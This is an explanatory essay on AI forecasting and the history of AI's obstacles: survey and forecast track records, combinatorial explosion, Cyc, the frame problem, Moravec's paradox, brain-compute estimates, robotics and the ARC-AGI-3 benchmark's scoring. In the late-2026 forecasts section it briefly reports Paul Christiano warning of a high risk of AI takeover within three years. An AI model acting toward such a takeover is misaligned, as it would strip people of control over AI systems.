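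When David Hilbert did try, in the early 1920s, he got the order backwards. As MIRI retells the story, he thought that probably everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof of a certain result about irrational powers. A mathematician proved the result about powers a few years later, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis remained unproven until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude.

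Many AI forecasts are based on an estimate of how many operations a brain performs each second. They predict human-level AI for the year when computers will match that number. This method works only if no new ideas are needed, and the forecasters often don't show that this is true.

### What seventy years of failure imply

Someone who trusts none of these judgements could still make a forecast from the record alone. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success after a run of failures. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). From the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2026, *n* is 70, so the chance is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent.

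For the next ten years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each year, which rise slightly as the failures accumulate:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The intermediate terms cancel, so the chance of at least one success is 10/81, about 12 per cent. By the same method, the chance reaches one half after 71 years, in 2097. Past failure alone is therefore a poor reason to rule out human-level AI in the next decade, because someone who knew only that people had tried and failed for seventy years should still give it about one chance in eight.

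The rule leaves out almost everything else that matters. It counts a year of work on the computers of 1956, which were far slower than a modern phone, the same as a year of work in 2026. It ignores partial progress, so it gives the same probability for a field on the verge of success as for one that has achieved nothing. Its starting assumption is also far too optimistic, since in 1956 it would have given a 10/11 chance of human-level AI within ten years, a bolder forecast than any Herbert Simon made. It also counts all seventy years as failures, which Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang would dispute.

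### Forecasts that were too late

Predictions about narrower milestones that AI has already passed have been wrong in both directions. Simon's chess forecast was thirty years too early. But in 1989, when David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion, most guessed too late. Of the 43 answers that MIRI reports, 13 were between 1992 and 1995, one was correct (1997), 28 were between 1998 and 2056, and one was "never". Programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and Ray Kurzweil got the date almost exactly right by extending the trend.

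Kurzweil's wider record is more mixed. In 1999 he published a long list of predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements and gave to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 27 per cent were "true", 15 per cent "weakly true", 46 per cent "false" or "weakly false", and 11 per cent unclassifiable. The combined 42 per cent for "true" and "weakly true" is respectable, since the predictions were often specific, but Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his judgement of his own success.

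Surveys of researchers give a broader view than individual forecasts, though the early ones were small and mostly reached enthusiasts. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, the median date for even odds of human-level AI was 2050, excluding the five of 35 respondents who thought it might never come. The largest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, polls people who have published at leading AI conferences on when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answers gave even odds by about 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. The date thus moved about fourteen years earlier between 2016 and 2023, whereas it would have moved seven years later if respondents always placed human-level AI the same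 distance away.

These figures are less reliable than they seem because they depend heavily on the wording of the question. The organisers asked a random part of the sample when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that the two questions should produce similar dates, since an occupation is just a complicated task. In 2023 the answer about occupations was 2116, sixty-nine years after the answer about tasks. The change of wording affected the forecast much more than seven years of progress in AI did. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined both wordings and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

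Researchers also forecast particular achievements, and their forecasts for mathematics have been far too cautious. More than 1,000 of them took part in a newer edition of the survey in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, came less than two years after the survey. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

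Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He checked his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. He had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed 100 billion in July.

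Not all recent forecasts were too low. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who forecast AI's 2025 progress in an online survey predicted benchmark results about as well as one could ask, but underestimated revenue. The respondents' median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

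Heads of AI companies, by contrast, have tended to predict advances too early. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five forecasts it has settled as misses, including these two. The site picks out the most prominent predictions, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they promised in six months generally took between six and eighteen.

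### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published one of the forecasts with the earliest dates for human-level AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

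Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only even odds that the AI researcher would exist before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the chance of so large an effect by that month had been less than 4 per cent. But METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, and much of the new forecast depends on that one estimate.

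Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His warning was about danger and included no numerical probability, but it makes sense only if he thinks AI could be capable enough to take over by 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the same month that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

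The investor Nathan Benaich also predicted that AGI would arrive in 2027 in his annual *State of AI Report*, published in October. Unusually, he grades his own predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But he did not define AGI, and Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will grade this prediction.

Staff at AI companies and the public have sharply different expectations of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, while only 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff see what the newest models can do, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to work there, and the staff's jobs may be easier to automate than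 most.

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters questioned in April and May 2026 gave a much more cautious forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

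Marcus has bet money with Miles Brundage that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
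| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026 | AGI, definitions vary | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Marcus, bet made at the end of 2024 | Eight of ten listed tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |

The AI Futures Project and the expert panel disagree about how fast AI will progress, and in particular about whether it will keep accelerating its own development. Differences in definition can't explain the gap between their forecasts. Outperforming top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard as meeting the panel's performance standard, yet Lifland and colleagues give it up to a 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's experts put only about a 20 per cent chance on AGI by 2039. The panel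 answered months before METR's estimate came out, and its forecast had already proved too slow on at least one measure. In April and May its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability, but METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

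## Why did early programs fail, and why was chess easier than sight?

Herbert Simon and his contemporaries expected the methods of their first programs to carry over from logic and board games to everything else people do, but mostly they did not. The programs could solve small, tidy problems but failed when a problem had very many possible solutions or required ordinary knowledge of the world. Chess, which many people had considered the height of intellect, turned out to be one of the easier goals. For decades, even the best laboratories could not build a machine that could pick out a cup on a cluttered table, which a toddler can do.

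### Combinatorial explosion

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. If a game runs to 80 moves, counting those of both players, there are 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, ways to play it. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. At that speed it would have needed more than 10¹⁰⁷ years to go through them all, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. This growth is called a combinatorial explosion, because every further step multiplies the number of possibilities. Faster computers barely help, because a machine 35 times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time.

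Chess programs therefore ignore most possibilities. A program looks a limited number of moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a rough score, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. It then chooses the move with the best score, assuming that the opponent will make the strongest replies. It can also skip whole branches. Suppose it has found one safe move and is checking a second, and it would lose its queen to the first reply it considers. It does not need to check the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first.

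This trick, alpha–beta pruning, saves the most work when the program tries the strongest moves first. To look 14 moves ahead, it then has to examine about 2 × 35⁷ positions (roughly 10¹¹) instead of 35¹⁴ (roughly 4 × 10²¹). Deep Blue looked 14 moves ahead on average, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). At Deep Blue's speed, examining the smaller number of positions would take about eleven minutes, and the larger more than 600,000 years. Programs use heuristics to choose which moves to try first. Many also use them to discard moves that merely look bad, at the risk of missing a good one.

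Heuristics worked best in small worlds. Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis showed that a program could find all the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. As Brooks recounts, other researchers then felt free to leave out the camera and give their programs a description of the blocks. This "blocks world" was the main test bed for AI for decades. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements of stacks, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. With a handful of blocks, a few rules, such as clearing the top of a block before lifting it, kept the search short. Nobody had such rules for a kitchen, which contains thousands of objects.

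In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review it. His two-month review, the *Lighthill Report* (1973), identified the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program is given more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster than the number of facts. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth had rapidly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. Programs for table-top worlds and puzzles worked only when programmers had put in a substantial amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example of success was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, using detailed chemical knowledge that its programmers had collected. Lighthill saw this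 reliance on human knowledge as a setback for AI, because much of the intelligence came from people.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the main scientific problem, which was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. But he conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics. The two men largely agreed that general methods with little knowledge behind them had not worked. Lighthill took this as a reason to doubt that AI was a coherent field, while McCarthy saw it as a research problem.

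### Common sense

Translation showed how much knowledge people use without noticing. In the 1950s, American agencies paid for a large project to translate scientific texts from Russian, using programs that relied on dictionaries and grammar. But grammar does not settle what a sentence means. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) compares "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The two sentences have the same form, so a reader must know something about kings and mothers to tell that all Swedes share one king but not one mother.

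In 1966 an advisory committee to the US government, ALPAC, found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Claude Shannon had seen the difficulty in 1963, when he wrote that a program would need at least a primitive notion of the meaning to produce a first-rate translation.

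Doug Lenat, an American computer scientist, set out in 1984 to write down the missing knowledge. His earlier programs, which searched for mathematical discoveries, started well but stalled once they had exhausted the rules he gave them. He decided that a program first needed a broad base of common sense. His new project, Cyc, employed people to type in that base by hand as statements in a logical language. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that nobody eats while asleep, and that halving a lump of peanut butter produces two smaller lumps, whereas halving a table does not produce two tables. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader knows them. Cyc's inference engine combined the statements to draw conclusions. Lenat expected Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and to run its own scientific experiments.

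In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. According to a history by Yuxi Liu that *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, at a cost of 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, but the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Each assertion cost only about seven dollars, but even with more than a hundred times the planned number, Cyc still could not learn on its own.

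Cyc found some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that after 31 years Lenat considered it ready. Liu's *Cyc* finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company made matters worse, since outsiders could seldom test Cyc. Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) calls it "a magnificent experiment", but Wolfram never managed to use it himself.

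In the last months of his life, Lenat wrote a defence of systems like Cyc with Gary Marcus. They argue that such a system can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from, which the language models of 2023 could not do. They admit that a logical language rich enough to express anything one can say in English makes the inference engine run much too slowly, because the combinatorial explosion returns. They say Cyc had ways around this and could reason in real time, but they still recommend combining its methods with those of language models.

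### The frame problem

A program that plans actions also needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this "frame problem" in 1969. Suppose a program has recorded that a block is blue and on the table, and then paints the block red. A rule about painting lets the program conclude that the block is now red, but not that it is still on the table. The programmer can add a statement that painting a block doesn't change its position, but every action needs such a statement for every property it doesn't affect. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to nearly 100,000 statements.

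To avoid this, the programmers of STRIPS, the planning program for the robot Shakey, listed the facts that each action made true and the facts it made false. The program assumed that everything else stayed the same. This method works in a blocks world, where a programmer can list every effect. In a house, the effects depend on the circumstances. Someone who switches off a socket to silence a radio may also thaw the freezer, and a programmer would have to think of that in advance.

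Logicians tried to state the convention as a general rule: assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how the rule could fail, using an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The man should die, but the rule equally allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and he lives. In each story one thing changes that might have stayed the same, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the sensible one. Logicians later repaired this case, but their repairs still relied on someone writing down what causes what.

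Lenat and Marcus treat whether a fact holds at another time as a question of probability. If you own a house today, you probably owned it two years ago and will probably still own it in three years. The probability falls as the interval grows, and a divorce may lower it abruptly. This is closer to how people think, but in a hand-written system someone has to supply a suitable probability curve for each kind of fact and anticipate the events that would disrupt it.

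### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, so missing rules were not the real problem. A chess master sees at a glance which part of the board matters and calculates only there. A listener picks the right meaning of an ambiguous word from the situation, without working through the alternatives. If he was right, the rules that experts give a programmer will leave out most of their skill.

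Muehlhauser found that AI researchers rarely answered Dreyfus, and that those who did often misrepresented his argument. In the best-known reply, in 1968, Seymour Papert of MIT called the argument "a budget of fallacies". Dreyfus had emphasized how badly the programs of the time played chess, and in 1967 an MIT program, Mac Hack, beat him. His opponents enjoyed this, but it proved little, because Dreyfus was not a strong player and his argument was about how strong players think.

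Historians still disagree about Dreyfus. Some think he was badly informed and that researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He grants that Dreyfus wrote carelessly. Dreyfus often said something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running hand-written rules of the kind then in use. Many of those statements are literally false, since neural networks run on digital computers. But as criticism of hand-written rules, they have held up well for sight and language, where systems that learn from examples have replaced such rules.

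Chess fits his argument less well. Deep Blue's builders gave it a scoring formula, tuned with grandmasters' help, and enough speed to search vast numbers of moves. It matched experts' results without seeing the board as they do. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy had also wrongly predicted that master-level chess would require programs to recognise "chess ideas", and that better searching alone would not be enough.

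### Moravec's paradox

Speed could replace insight in chess because the rules are exact, nothing is hidden, and a person can type in a whole position in a few seconds. In 1988 Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. For example, choosing a chess move is easier for a robot than picking up the piece.

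Moravec used evolution to explain why chess was easier for computers than sight. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Seeing seems easy only because human brains have become so good at it. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that people find it hard because they are new to it and bad at it, not because it is especially difficult.

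Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks that a skill's age alone cannot explain why it is hard for computers. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Communication fails this condition because being good at it helps little if the rest of the species is bad at it. Erdil also suggests that the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo ordinary ones. Walking looks easy because evolution has pushed nearly everyone close to the same high standard. Mathematics looks hard because a great mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one.

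The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether in his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026). He points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would compare how hard a fair sample of all tasks is for people and for machines. Many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both, but researchers find them too dull to discuss. Others, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. The tasks that attract attention are easy for one and hard for the other, so anyone who looks only at those will see a paradox.

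The early history partly supports him. Brooks explains that researchers in the early 1960s who wanted to work on vision had to photograph a scene, make a print, wrap it round a rotating drum and move it past a single light sensor. Games, logic and typed sentences needed no such equipment, which is one reason so much early work was on them and so little on sight. But the choice of problems can't explain everything. By the 1970s researchers at several laboratories were trying hard to build robots with eyes and hands, and Lighthill reported that they were all disenchanted. The computers took a long time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and the engineers were struggling to match the coordination that an octopus can learn.

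Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, but perhaps it depends on the older abilities. The programs Moravec had in mind reasoned well only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and failed when they needed common sense. On this view, whether a task is closed or open matters more than whether it involves reasoning. Narayanan suspects that AI gets very good at something when it can check its own attempts easily and accurately, as it can in chess but not in law.

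His essay also calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. In mathematics that view is now out of date, because in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had managed alone. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. The result does fit Narayanan's point about checking well, since a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. His claim that the paradox has no predictive power also looks doubtful. In December 2024 Erdil used it to forecast that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. That order has held so far. But Erdil also considered how much training data each task offers, and there is far more computer code to learn from than recordings of plumbers' hands, so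 his success does not establish that evolution is the reason.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec had a second explanation for the failure of sight, which was that the computers were far too slow. To say how much too slow, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, and he started with the retina. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and neuroscientists understand it better than most of the brain. About a million nerve fibres carry its output, each reporting on an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The calculation is then:

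1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this estimate against chess. A program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second were equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded plausible too.

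Moravec's own estimate rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold.

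The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough later attempt in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal-type numbers per second. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more fully might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

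Carlsmith puts more weight on counting signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Each probably handles between one signal every ten seconds and one every second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second across the brain. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10 per cent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a paper from January 2026, still uses his figure of 10¹⁵.

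Some much higher figures are for running a model of the brain's internal workings, whereas Carlsmith estimates only what it takes to perform the same tasks as a brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ for running such a model of a human brain, depending on how much biological detail it includes. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) also arrives at higher numbers than Carlsmith's, by treating the brain as a particular type of chip. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), there is no standard answer to how much a brain computes, because it depends on which events in a neuron one counts as operations.

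| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Erdil, 2024 | Signals between neurons | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
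| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | Brain modelled as a chip | About 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ |

### What the shortage of computing power explains

By any of these estimates, the early machines were far too weak. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions a second, a thousandth of what Moravec thought the retina alone required. Other computers became vastly more powerful over those thirty years, but AI laboratories had less money for each researcher and bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception because it brought publicity, so computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers. In forty years, the number of move sequences a chess program could explore rose ten-millionfold.

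The argument over how much this mattered began in the 1970s between Moravec and his Stanford adviser, McCarthy. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the laboratory's computer would take 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel image. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations a second. Even after allowing for shortcuts, he thought it would take 100,000 of the laboratory's computers to match human vision. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI to early aviation, where people without powerful engines struggled over the finer points of wing design.

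McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, was not convinced. He believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that even a billion times the power might not be enough with the ideas of the time. He also objected that if researchers knew how to solve vision by brute force and lacked only speed, they could run the solution slowly. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one image would take 160,000 seconds, less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

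Modern vision networks show that each position was partly right. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that one of them, ResNet-152, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image. A 1970s computer doing a million operations a second could have done that in about three hours, if it had had enough memory. In that sense McCarthy was right that a good enough program would have run, slowly, on the machines of his day. But training ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ operations, which would have taken the same computer some 300,000 years. Since nobody has ever written a comparable program by hand, the shortage of computing power mattered most because it prevented researchers from finding one through training.

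New ideas mattered as well. Narayanan says researchers had largely established the scientific ideas behind deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in the 1980s, but the breakthrough in vision had to wait until about 2012, when people started using graphics processors for AI. According to Brooks, networks with a dozen layers needed far more computing power, a change in how each unit responds to its inputs, and a way of training the network in stages. Moravec's own forecast also shows the limits of counting operations. He expected hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, and by 2020 a processor costing about 10,000 dollars could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, but nobody had built a human-level machine with one.

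### How learned networks got past the obstacles

Moravec noticed in 1998 that faster computers were changing the way people wrote programs. When computers ran a million instructions a second, experts refined the best vision programs by hand. At a hundred million, programs had too many adjustable numbers for anyone to set, and they worked better when they learned the values. Programs that read printed text went through this change in the 1990s. In speech recognition, a group at Carnegie Mellon University trained a program called Sphinx II on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. Lighthill had called money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" twenty years earlier.

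Neural networks took this further by learning the heuristics that earlier programmers had to invent. The combinatorial explosion is as bad as ever, but a network can learn which possibilities to ignore. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself. From these it learned to pick out the few promising moves in a position and estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a tiny part of the tree.

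Language models learned a great deal of common sense, including much of what Lenat's staff had typed in by hand, from text that people had written for other reasons. The early ones had odd gaps. In 2023 ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

Networks avoid the frame problem more than they solve it. A network that predicts what will happen next has no list of facts to update after each action. In the examples it learned from, blocks generally stay where they are when someone paints them, so it predicts that they will. Programmers don't have to write 100,000 statements, but they can't guarantee that the prediction will be right in an unusual case. Similarly, experts no longer have to put the skills that Dreyfus described into words if there are enough examples of people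 using them, but such examples are scarce for physical skills.

### Robots in November 2026

Machines that see and move have improved a great deal but still lag behind programs that work with text. Self-driving cars are the most mature example. Waymo, Google's sister company, began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. Driving is easier to automate than handling objects because a car has only a few controls and is supposed to avoid contact. A robot hand has to grip objects that slip, bend and get in each other's way.

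*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the announcement of a new model for robots on 10 November, reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with a 96 per cent success rate. The builders of Shakey could not have attempted factory work like this, but the trial is only a proof of concept. If a robot worked all day at that rate, with about one failure in 25 attempts, someone would have to stay nearby to put things right. Lighthill thought AI should compete with conventional engineering, and his example was an automatic landing system for aircraft that had to fail less than once in ten million landings.

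General-purpose language models can also control robots, but less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

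## What do the best AI systems of 2026 still do badly, and is any of it out of reach?

AI still does badly at several kinds of work, including handling objects, and researchers disagree about whether the causes are permanent. A weakness that looks deep can disappear within months. In March 2026 the best models scored about 0.5 per cent on a set of simple computer games that members of the public could work out at first sight, and in November a model scored 100 per cent. One group, however, claims to have proved that learning from data can never produce human-like intelligence.

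### The games AI learned in six months

The games make up ARC-AGI-3, the newest of François Chollet's puzzle benchmarks. In the earlier versions, a model had to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it needed a new benchmark because models were doing well on the earlier ones by late 2025, and it suspected that developers had trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

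In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players must rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation built 135 games, published 25 and kept the other 110 for testing.

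A system scores more if it finishes a level in fewer moves. If a typical successful person needed *h* moves and the system needed *a*, its score for the level is:

(*h*/*a*)²

In ARC Prize's examples, a system that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Only moves count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Later levels carry more weight: the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system matches the person on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is then:

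(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47 per cent

The benchmark score is the average over all games. A system gets a little extra credit for a level if it needs fewer moves than the person, but it can't score more than 100 per cent on a game.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and concluded that people can solve every game. This meant only that at least two people had finished each game on their first attempt. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Only two of 14 people finished the game bp35. The comparison for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck on it, so a system that scores 100 per cent does much better than an average person would.

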